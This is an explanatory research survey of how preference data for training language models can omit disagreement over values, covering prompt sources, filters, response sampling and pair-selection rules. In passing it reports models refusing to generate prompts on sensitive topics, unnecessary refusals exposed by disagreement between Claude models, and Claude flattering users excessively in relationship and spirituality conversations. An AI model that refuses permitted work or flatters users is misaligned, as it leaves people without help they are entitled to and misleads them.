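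Another method starts from pairs of conflicting values. Many researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which divides human values into a small number of basic kinds. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses 12 such pairs in 36 scenarios. In one scenario, which sets power against universalism, an upstream country plans a huge water project that would devastate its neighbours' environment. In another, which sets achievement against benevolence, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse.

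Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used the same idea on a far larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's responses, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". For each pair, they had three language models write a user request that forced a choice between the two values. The models then wrote two slanted versions of each request, one favouring each value, because neutral requests were too easy to answer evasively. One resulting prompt was a request for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

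The researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, leaving more than 410,000 prompts. From these they chose 300,000 that differed enough from each other and gave them to 12 leading models. Another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. On more than 220,000 prompts, at least two models differed significantly, and on more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially.

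That is a large supply of difficult prompts, but nobody has shown that people disagree about them. The scores measure disagreement between models. Twelve models may split on a question that people find easy, or give the same answer to a question that divides a country. The list of values also comes from Claude's own responses, so it misses any value that Claude doesn't express. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* reuses 43,960 of the prompts and found that the values a model favours on them only sometimes predict its behaviour elsewhere.

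### Prompts from surveys

Surveys, unlike lists of values, provide evidence that people really disagree. The simplest method uses the survey questions as prompts. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests models on 2,088 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, together with the distribution of answers in each country. The split on each question is therefore known before anyone collects labels. But few people send a chatbot a multiple-choice question about their trust in parliament, and a split on the question doesn't establish how people would judge two full responses to it.

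*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tries to bridge that gap by turning survey answers into realistic requests. It uses the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from nationally representative samples totaling 156,658 people in 92 countries. It sorts the survey's questions into 59 groups and removes 18 about facts or personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. The remaining 41 are about how people ought to act.

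They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. For each person and question group, a language model received the person's demographic profile and answers. It wrote a request that raised the same tension, a response in line with the person's answers, and a response that took a plausible opposing stance. A second step expanded the responses to the length and style of a normal chatbot answer. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, all in English.

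Most of the differences between countries remained after this process. With five countries to choose from, a simple classifier identified a person's country 89% of the time from the original survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated responses. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Differences between people in the same country also stayed about as large as in the survey.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a small Llama model separately on the data for each of the five countries. This brought its answers closer to each country's cultural profile, as measured in a different study, reducing the average error by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India). The probability that people found the trained model's responses more typical of their country than the original model's was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. But the five trained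 models retained only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, or 30% with a different training method.

PLURAL shows that a developer can cover conflicts that rarely appear in logs. But no person compared the responses. A language model inferred from someone's survey answers which response they would prefer, so the labels miss any reaction to the responses themselves, such as that of the believer in the previous section who doesn't want a machine to talk about God. The data can also include only disagreements that the survey covers, and a questionnaire from 2017 doesn't cover how an AI companion should behave.

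### What filters remove

Developers rarely use every prompt they collect. They filter out prompts that seem dangerous or offensive, as Nvidia did with unsafe prompts for its HelpSteer3 dataset, and prompts that seem badly formed. Both safety and quality filters can also remove prompts that raise value conflicts.

Sometimes a prompt is missing because a model refused to write it. In the stress tests, 150,000 pairs with three versions each should have given 450,000 prompts, but roughly 9% are missing. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute the loss to refusals and incomplete generations. They also say that many attempts touched on sensitive topics, so the missing prompts are unlikely to be a random sample.

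People disagree about whether a model should help with some requests at all. Some think an adult who asks about the risks of a recreational drug deserves a straight answer, and others think any answer encourages drug use. If a filter removes the prompt as unsafe, annotators never see it, and their disagreement about it never reaches the preference data. Models from the same company can also differ on whether to help. In the stress tests, disagreements between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet exposed many unnecessary refusals.

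Quality filters can also remove conflicts. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) generates scenarios from pairs of Schwartz's values and has several language models judge them for genuine conflict, balanced rhetoric and two comparably defensible sides. The dataset keeps only scenarios with enough conflict and balance. These make clean tests, but real users often write lopsided prompts, such as an account of a family quarrel told entirely from their own side, and people may well disagree about whether the model should go along with the slant.

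Filtering is reasonable because annotators shouldn't have to read endless abuse, and a dataset full of instructions for weapons is itself a hazard. But a dataset can include controversy without much abuse. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues invited people to raise controversial subjects and released the conversations unmoderated, yet found toxic content in only 0.06% of them, less than in earlier datasets. Filtering PRISM for sensitive topics would have removed many of its disputes, whereas filtering for abusive language would have removed very few.

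Agarwal and colleagues included views in PLURAL that a safety filter would remove. If someone told the survey that bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to a job than women, PLURAL includes responses defending that view. Training changed the models' answers on gender equality very little, and the researchers suspect that the models' existing safety training limited the change. They leave open whether matching a country's views on gender equality would represent them faithfully or reproduce harmful bias. A developer may reasonably decide not to train on such responses but can still record the disagreement, because collecting a preference and training a model to satisfy it are separate decisions.

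### Do rare conflicts deserve any weight?

A developer could reply that this is appropriate, because models mostly face everyday requests and should train on them. If only five in 3,113 unguided conversations are about abortion, then abortion should make up about 0.16% of the data, and every extra prompt on it replaces one about cooking or code that would help more people. OpenAI provides some support for this view. It estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, partly because politically slanted requests are rare.

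The argument is sound for average usefulness, but weaker as a case for ignoring value conflicts, because a count of political prompts misses conflicts that aren't obvious from the prompt's wording. "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, contains no political or religious word. Huang and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for career advice, where the model has to weigh financial security against personal fulfilment and family expectations. OpenAI's own test includes everyday social questions that look apolitical, such as "Are young moms happy?", because the answer can still favour one side in what it emphasises.

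Rare conversations can still be numerous. OpenAI reported about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, so if one message in a thousand raised a serious conflict of values, that would be 18 million such messages a week. Models may also handle these conversations badly. Anthropic found that Claude agreed with or praised users excessively in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

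How often a question appears in the logs depends partly on how models already behave. People who get a refusal or a bland answer to a moral question may stop asking such questions. PRISM's participants gave refusals lower scores, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The number of prompts a developer collects on a subject doesn't have to match the weight those prompts get in training. Pollsters often interview extra members of a small group to get reliable estimates for it, then weight the answers down to the group's real share of the population. A developer could do the same with contested prompts. But no adjustment can recover the answers to a question that was never in the pool, a problem survey researchers call coverage error.

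## Candidate responses: which positions are on offer

When a prompt raises a conflict, annotators can express their disagreement about it only if the candidate responses take different sides. A model writes these responses. If all four replies to the grieving user are secular, for example, a believer can only choose among secular ones.

### Why repeated draws take the same side

Developers usually get candidates by temperature sampling, in which they send the model the same prompt several times and it writes each response independently. Suppose a model gives the grieving user a religious reply 4% of the time. The chance that four draws include at least one religious reply is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%, which is the rate that Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured for traditional values. Reaching 60% would take 23 draws, but annotators rarely see more than four responses. Real models probably vary more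 from prompt to prompt, and extra draws don't help on prompts where the model never gives a traditional reply.

Raising the temperature makes a model express rare positions more often, but it also produces more nonsense. A language model gives each possible next word a score z and picks it with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model follows the probabilities it learned, and higher temperatures make those probabilities more even. Suppose one early word decides whether the reply is religious, and the odds against that word are 24 to 1. At T = 2 the odds fall to the square root of that, about 4.9 to 1, so the share of religious replies rises from 4% to 17%. The temperature applies to every word, however, so a nonsensical word with odds of 10,000 to 1 against it now has odds of 100 to 1. If there is one such candidate for each word of a hundred-word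 reply, the reply will contain about one nonsensical word on average.

At temperatures that keep the text coherent, randomness mostly changes the phrasing. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was sent "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of 1, every reply began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower temperatures, down to zero, and found that the range of values in the responses didn't grow steadily with temperature.

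The narrowness starts early in training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) compared the copies that developers published after each training stage for two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. After general training on text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Responses to the same open-ended prompt were already close to paraphrases after that stage, before any preference training, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

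Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model on about 950 general examples and 35 metaphors, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model didn't use the sandwich, and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It picked up the sandwich metaphor only when the training data repeated it five to seven times. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies tendencies the model already has from its general training and rarely introduces new ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes more of the lack of diversity to preference training, and cites studies in which RLHF and direct preference optimization significantly reduced diversity. If both are right, the loss of diversity compounds, because developers prefer to draw candidates from a recent version of the model they are training. Each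 round of preference data then starts from a model that earlier rounds have already narrowed.

### Different models, similar answers

Drawing responses from several models should help if the models differ. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether they do by giving 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt, whereas only 31% of American students named oak first in a survey from around 2004. Across the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. One of the two exceptions was "country", where two thirds of the students named the United States and the models almost never did. The comparison is loose because the students listed as many examples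 as they could, and Parikh used only the first.

Parikh also found that 47 of the 105 models, as their providers serve them, did not apply a temperature setting of zero. These include every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. A developer who collects candidate responses through such a service may be unable to control the temperature.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied longer answers to 100 open-ended prompts based on real chatbot logs, with 50 responses per prompt from each model. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, when asked to describe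 some iPhone cases, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Some of this similarity may be ordinary for two answers to the same question. Jiang and colleagues compared these responses only with responses to unrelated prompts, and they acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but less than it first seemed. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these prompts would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but abandoned it because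 they suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

The bigger difficulty for preference data is that embedding similarity is a poor measure of whether two responses take the same position. A religious and a secular condolence could score as very similar despite taking opposite sides, because they share a topic, a length and a gentle tone. Two secular condolences could score as less similar because one is written as a list.

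People also disagree about similar candidate responses. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of responses, and the judges often split. If both responses take the same position, the judges can only be disagreeing about something else, such as style or length. So a developer can't infer from frequent disagreement in the labels that the candidates covered the positions people hold.

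### What 15,000 people chose and 21 models wrote

To measure positions directly, Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. Inglehart and Welzel applied factor analysis to questions about the importance of God, national pride, whether abortion is justifiable and similar matters. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers.

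The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People with traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, while those with secular-rational values stress reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People with survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to have low trust and to be wary of outsiders. Those with self-expression values favour environmental protection, gender equality, tolerance of foreigners and of gay people, and a say in public decisions. The religious condolence leans toward traditional values, and career advice that puts a steady salary first leans toward survival values.

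A pilot with about 200 people per country compared the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions with two others: views on gender roles, and individualism versus collectivism. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions separated people best, so the researchers based 70% of the main survey's 60 prompts on them. The prompts were everyday requests, such as asking for productivity tips or what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. A Llama model wrote responses expressing different values, and the researchers picked three by hand for each prompt, one for each end of a dimension and one that balanced the two. The fourth option was the model's ordinary reply.

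The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one response to each. The secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced response 0.5, and the traditional or survival response 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of their scores on that dimension.

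The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced response and scored it on the same scale. In a check against responses the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time.

People's scores in all five countries were spread around the balanced position. In English, the models' scores were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues counted a person as matched by the models if that person scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension, and 41% of people did. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

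The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though they clustered less tightly. In Hindi, some moved toward traditional and survival values. The human results looked similar across countries, so nearly all the disagreement on these prompts was within countries. A developer could record much of that disagreement with annotators from a single country, provided the candidate responses differed.

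One reason to treat the 41% with caution is that it leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama reply. People picked that reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected if all four options were equally appealing. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the ordinary reply usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which made the sets lopsided. When they put the choices back, people's scores shifted toward self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational. A developer could fairly argue that Americans usually liked the ordinary reply best. The survey can't show whether they liked its values or found it better written than responses produced to illustrate a value.

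The exclusion also means that each person's score rests on very few choices. An average American saw 14 prompts on the two dimensions and picked one of the three curated responses on five or six of them, or roughly three per dimension. Someone who picks at random among those three responses will land away from the balanced position 74% of the time after three choices. Some of the spread among people is therefore noise, and the models' scores contain much less of it because they average over all the prompts. Noise can't explain why 21 models are in the same corner, but it does make the 41% weaker evidence of how many people the models fail than of where the models stand.

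### Asking for four answers at once

When a model generates responses independently, it writes each one without access to the others, so it has no way to avoid repetition. Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They implement it with a single instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one text, so it can make each response differ from those before it. The instruction doesn't name any particular value, such as religion or security.

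Averaged across models, the share of four-response sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%. When prompted this way, Llama 3.3 wrote the procrastinating user one reply that offered a distraction, one that asked about the task and suggested breaking it into steps, and two that defended rest or spontaneity. The models could evidently write responses with other values but rarely did so without being asked. Even so, 40% of the new sets had no traditional response and 47% had no survival response.

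Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the wider choice makes any difference to training. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and made three versions that differed only in the candidates:

- four independent draws from one Llama model
- the original PRISM responses, drawn independently from 21 models
- four responses that one Llama model wrote together

They used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing. For each of the four values, an AI judge, again GPT-4o, played an annotator who always favours that value. For example, it picked the most traditional response in every set, or the most secular-rational.

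They trained two Llama models with four methods. The simplest, prompt steering, just put ten examples of the judge's choices into the prompt. The other three changed the model itself: supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, direct preference optimization on chosen and rejected pairs, and a kind of reinforcement learning in which the judge compared the model's new attempts with responses from the dataset. The same judge then compared each trained model with the original. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect on the value in question. These are the win rates for the smaller Llama model after direct preference optimization:

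| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, four written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

When responses were drawn independently, most win rates were close to 50%. Using 21 models helped a little with the neglected values and raised the win rate of fine-tuning for survival values to between 60% and 65%. When responses were written together, the three fine-tuning methods reached roughly 70% to 90%, with exceptions at both ends. Results for secular-rational values ranged only from 55% to 70%, possibly because the models already leaned that way. Prompt steering was erratic, reaching 86% for self-expression with the larger model but 43% for survival with the smaller one, which was worse than no steering.

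Using an AI judge strengthens the negative result. Human annotators get tired, waver and care about other things, so training on their labels could fail for many reasons. This judge applied one criterion to every set of responses. When training on its choices still failed, the most likely reason is that the candidates differed too little on the value being judged. If they didn't differ, the judge declared a tie and the procedure picked a winner arbitrarily, so the label carried no information about that value.

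The positive result is harder to interpret. The judge, GPT-4o, both chose the training labels and graded the trained models, so a model that learned GPT-4o's idea of "traditional" would score well even if believers found its replies hollow. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge agreed with them 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival one. Each training run also used labels from only one side. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a single consistent preference when the candidate responses express it, but not what happens when believers and secular people label the same sets.

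### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues later released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people in the five countries of the survey. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. In each one, a person picks a favourite from four responses. In the first turn of a conversation, a Llama model wrote three of the responses together, and the fourth was its ordinary reply. In later turns, it wrote all four together. Annotators were told to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, whereas many preference projects have people apply a rubric.

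Community Alignment's annotators first judged a set of fixed prompts and then wrote their own, following the same wording PRISM used to ask its participants for something important to them. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, so any disagreement over those prompts is directly visible. *MixDPO* (2026) uses Community Alignment and PRISM to test a training method for differing preferences, and treats Anthropic's HH dataset as the comparatively uniform control.

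The fixed prompts exist so that many people can judge the same one. A Llama model drafted them from a list of uses such as travel, shopping, professional writing and life advice, with instructions to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights. The fixed prompts are therefore unlikely to show how ten people divide over a reply about abortion. An annotator may have raised abortion in their own conversation, but usually only that annotator judged the replies.

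Zhang and colleagues also provide subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They didn't manage to balance them by education, and every annotator needed some English, even those who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese.

### Who decides what counts as diverse

When a model is instructed to represent "diverse values", which values appear depends on the model. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was asked for four diverse replies to the procrastinating user, all four welcomed the break. Every response that Community Alignment's annotators saw came from one version of Llama, so the dataset includes only the range of positions that this model produces when prompted for variety.

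Asking models for variety can also just make them converge on a different answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian, and three fruits made up 84%. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for metaphors without clichés or cast the model as a poet with startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. Both studies drew each answer separately. If a model writes four answers together, they won't all be durian, but the same four fruits may appear every time. Sets of condolences could likewise always contain a Christian reply, a stoic one, a therapeutic one and a practical one, and never a reply from a tradition in which the living make offerings to their dead.

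When a minority position does appear among the candidate responses, it may be a caricature. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on the diversity of model outputs, reports that models tend to put minority identities in rigid, often stigmatised roles and to write about them more predictably. A devout widow might reject a reply that piles up blessings because nobody in her congregation talks like that. Her choice would be recorded as a preference for the secular reply, and the dataset would understate how many people want a religious one.

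Widely spaced options can also make people who want the same reply appear to disagree. Suppose everyone would most like a reply that mentions faith lightly and then asks how the user is coping. If they have to choose between a sermon and a reply that calls prayer a distraction, they may divide evenly. Poll questions that omit a middle answer have the same problem. The survey gives some reason for concern, since many people preferred the ordinary reply to any of the curated ones.

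Including an ordinary, moderate reply in the first turn, as Community Alignment does, helps show whether annotators are split mostly over the extremes. If both camps move to the moderate reply, they were. But a popular moderate reply can also hide a real conflict. To detect both problems, a developer could show that reply to a random half of the annotators and compare the two halves' choices.

Designers can also name the positions themselves instead of leaving the choice to the model. CoVal's developers had a model write responses from simulated viewpoints, and PLURAL's developers used survey answers. This gives designers more control over which positions appear, but they won't see disagreement on any dimension they leave out. The evidence for negatively correlated sampling has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested its benefit for training only on the two Inglehart-Welzel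 dimensions, and a judge that scores only those two can't detect whether the candidates also differ on, for example, how much a machine should comfort people.

Prompting in different languages also varies the responses, and it requires no list. When a small Llama model was asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, its response in English emphasized civic engagement and inclusivity, while its response in Hindi emphasized neutrality, free access and saving time. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating responses in one language and translating them into another, but they haven't tried it. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) lists prompting in several languages among the existing ways to widen the range of a model's responses, along with crowds that combine people and models.

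People can also supply positions that the candidate responses lack. In the pilot for the survey, participants who liked none of the responses could describe the one they wanted, and for four prompts everyone wrote their own. This can add a position that the model didn't generate and the researchers didn't think of, but it takes more effort than a click, and someone has to read the results. Annotators for Community Alignment chose from the four responses on the screen and could say they wanted something else only in a follow-up message or, where the form asked for one, in an explanation.

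## Pair selection: which comparisons are shown and kept

When one of the four replies to the grieving user is religious, three of the six possible pairs compare two secular replies and can't record a disagreement about religion. In general, if m of k replies are religious and the rest are secular, m(k − m) of the k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs are mixed, meaning they compare a religious reply with a secular one. Two religious and two secular replies give four mixed pairs out of six, the most possible with four replies. With only one religious reply, the share of mixed pairs is 2/k, which falls as secular replies are added. If there are 30 replies and one is religious, only one random pair in 15 is mixed.

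A developer can avoid the problem by showing annotators the whole set, as Community Alignment does. An annotator's choice of favourite then implies three pairs. All three cross the religious-secular divide if the favourite is the religious reply, and one does if it is a secular reply. If 40% of annotators want a religious reply, 60% of the implied pairs cross the divide on average. But many pipelines show people only two replies, so the developer needs a rule for choosing them.

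### What each rule does to the share

Most selection rules use scores that a reward model or an AI judge has already given the replies. The table uses two versions of the set. In the first, the secular replies score 9, 7 and 3 out of 10 and the religious one scores 6. In the second, the secular replies score 9, 7 and 6 and the religious one scores 3.

| Rule | Crossing pairs if the religious reply scores 6 | If it scores 3 |
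|---|---|---|
| Any pair at random | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Best reply with a random other | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Best reply with the worst | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Any pair at least 4 points apart | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The two closest scores | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

If a reply's outlook were unrelated to its score, each rule would average one half over many prompts, but the rules would still differ in which crossing pairs they show. Pairing the best reply with the worst shows annotators the religious reply only when it is the best or worst of the set, and annotators may then choose based on its quality rather than their values.

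### How a quality gap hides a value gap

The Bradley-Terry formula can show the size of this effect. Let q be the secular reply's advantage in quality, which all annotators judge the same way, and let v be how strongly each annotator's outlook favors the reply that matches it. A secular annotator then picks the secular reply with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(q + v))), and a religious annotator picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(q − v))). The next table sets v at 2 in every row, so the annotators' values don't change.

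| Quality advantage of the secular reply (q) | Secular annotators who pick it | Religious annotators who pick it | One annotator from each camp disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 79% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 99.97% | 98% | 2% |

In the last row, nearly everyone, believers included, picks a graceful secular letter over a clumsy prayer. The labels look like consensus, although the two groups' values differ as much as they did in the first row. How often this happens in real data depends on how strongly values influence people's choices compared with quality, and v = 2 is only an assumption.

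Real scores don't fully separate quality from outlook. A reward model that has learned from mostly secular winners may give the religious reply a low score because it is religious. A score-gap filter would then keep the pair, even though people might well disagree about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models often give very different scores to responses that divide people. One of their models, trained on combined scores from HelpSteer2, put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average where annotators agreed, and 1.34 apart where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A filter on that gap would keep many contested pairs along with the agreed ones, because neither a large gap nor a small one reliably shows whether people disagree.

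### Strong against weak

The cheapest way to get a quality gap is to have a strong model write one response and a weak model write the other. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) also do without a judge and count the larger model's response as the preferred one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the same model's original preference dataset, which used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of labelling by GPT-4o, had raised the score to 63.0. When they had GPT-4o judge the Qwen pairs, it chose the larger model's response 80.5% of the time.

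The Allen Institute for AI used this method at scale for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one generated the rejected ones. For the chat version, the developers added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. They first generated the responses for these pairs with newer, better models, but the result was no better than their old dataset. They suspect that the responses had all become so good that the preferred and rejected ones differed too little. So they included responses from weak models in every set and used the worst response as the rejected one. That raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 57.4, and combining these pairs with the strong-versus-weak ones raised it to 60.4.

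No person compares the responses in a strong-versus-weak pair, so people's disagreements can't enter the data at all. The data can still come down on one side of a value conflict, because the label favours any trait that the larger model shows more often. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how accurately such a trait predicts the label:

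accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Here p_c is the share of the larger model's responses that have the trait, and p_r is the smaller model's share. They tested this on stylistic traits such as bold type, but the arithmetic is the same for a religious outlook. Suppose the larger model writes a religious condolence 4% of the time and the smaller one 12% of the time. Being secular then predicts the label with only 54% accuracy across all pairs, but when one reply is religious and the other secular, the secular reply wins 77% of the time, even though nobody has expressed a preference for it. Curci and colleagues also show that a trait can look neutral across a whole dataset while strongly predicting the label in opposite directions on different kinds of prompt.

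Training can exaggerate a small but consistent difference. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses with three bold headings over responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 bold headings per response to 81. Neither group of researchers tested whether training also exaggerates a slight preference for certain values.

The two groups disagree about how well the method works. When Curci and colleagues trained a small Olmo model on data from single pairs of models, its average score fell by 0.14 points. Training it on a dataset with replies from many models and an AI judge raised the score by 4.8 points. Using replies from nine models, still without a judge, gave better results than single pairs for three of the four models they trained. Using more models also weakens accidental links between a trait and the label, but only if the trait is unrelated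 to model strength. If stronger models are generally more secular, the preferred replies will still tend to be secular, however many models contribute.

### Asking where the reward model is unsure

Active learning methods pick the comparisons whose labels should improve a model most. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods with simpler ones. Thirty models each wrote a response to every prompt. A group of small neural networks then scored each response, and the spread of their scores, σ, measured the uncertainty in that response's score, r. This gave each response an upper score, r + βσ, and a lower score, r − βσ, where the constant β sets the width of the range.

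A rule called InfoMax uses these bounds to pick the pair (i, j) that maximises

p_high(i beats j) − p_low(i beats j)

The Bradley-Terry formula gives p_high when it uses i's upper score and j's lower score, and p_low when it uses i's lower score and j's upper score. For example, suppose β is 1 and the two responses in each pair have equal average scores. If σ is 0.2 for both responses in the first pair, the chance that i wins lies between 40% and 60%. If σ is 1 for both responses in the second pair, the chance lies between 12% and 88%, so InfoMax picks the second pair.

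This rule could help a rare position at first, because a religious reply unlike most of the earlier data may well get an uncertain score and be sent to annotators. But the uncertainty is about the score, and it shrinks as labels come in. Suppose half of the annotators firmly prefer the religious reply and half firmly prefer the secular one. After enough labels, the networks give the two replies nearly equal scores with little spread, and InfoMax selects other pairs, even though the population is still as divided as it could be.

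*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead queries near-ties, the pairs with the smallest differences in score. This rule keeps returning to pairs that split people evenly and to pairs where nobody prefers either reply, since both kinds have equal scores. It passes over lopsided conflicts, because if 90% of people want one reply and 10% want the other, the best-fitting score gap is 2.2, far from a tie.

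Some methods combine two kinds of uncertainty. *CoAct* (2026) describes one that first picks the prompts on which the language model's output is most unpredictable, then picks the response pairs whose ranking is least certain. If a model reliably answers prompts about grief with the same secular advice, the first step could exclude those prompts, and any disagreement over that advice would be lost before pairs were formed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a similar two-step method with random pair selection under the same labelling budget and finds random selection hard to beat.

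Other methods choose the annotator as well as the pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes them as sending comparisons to the people whose expertise should be most useful for learning the reward. This makes sense for medical questions, but it is hard to say who is an expert on whether a condolence should mention God.

### Why developers filter anyway

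The results from Melikidze and colleagues show why developers like large gaps. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on datasets that differed only in how pairs were selected, and separately trained a reward model on each dataset. The figures are improvements over the starting model, in percentage points. The last rule, DeltaUCB, is their own and maximises p_high alone, which favours pairs that might have a large gap.

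| Rule | Chat model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best with worst | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Strong with weak (two Qwen models) | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

For the chat model, pairs with a large gap did far better than random pairs, and the most uncertain pairs did worse. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the researchers' own rules beat training on 60,000 random ones, which is a strong argument for selecting pairs carefully when each label costs a dollar or more. Labels on close pairs are also partly random, so developers who buy them often get noise.

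These experiments can't show how much recorded disagreement the filters remove. An AI judge labelled most of the pairs, scoring responses on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The benchmarks test skills such as arithmetic, so a dataset could lose all trace of a religious minority's views without lowering any of the scores.

Widening the gap also helps only up to a point. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, gains levelled off once the preferred responses were about 0.55 points better on a five-point scale. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit and still leave annotators some room to choose by their values.

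### Keeping what AI evaluators agree on

Some filters require several AI evaluators to agree before a response gets into the data. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a strict example called DMAPO. A Mistral model wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of a small Qwen model scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness, and a fourth copy deducted up to 0.15 points for flaws such as unsupported claims. A response counted as desirable if all three scores were at least 7 and as undesirable if all three were at most 4, provided the scores didn't vary too much. The filter kept 1,871 of the 54,236 responses (3.45%) and discarded the rest.

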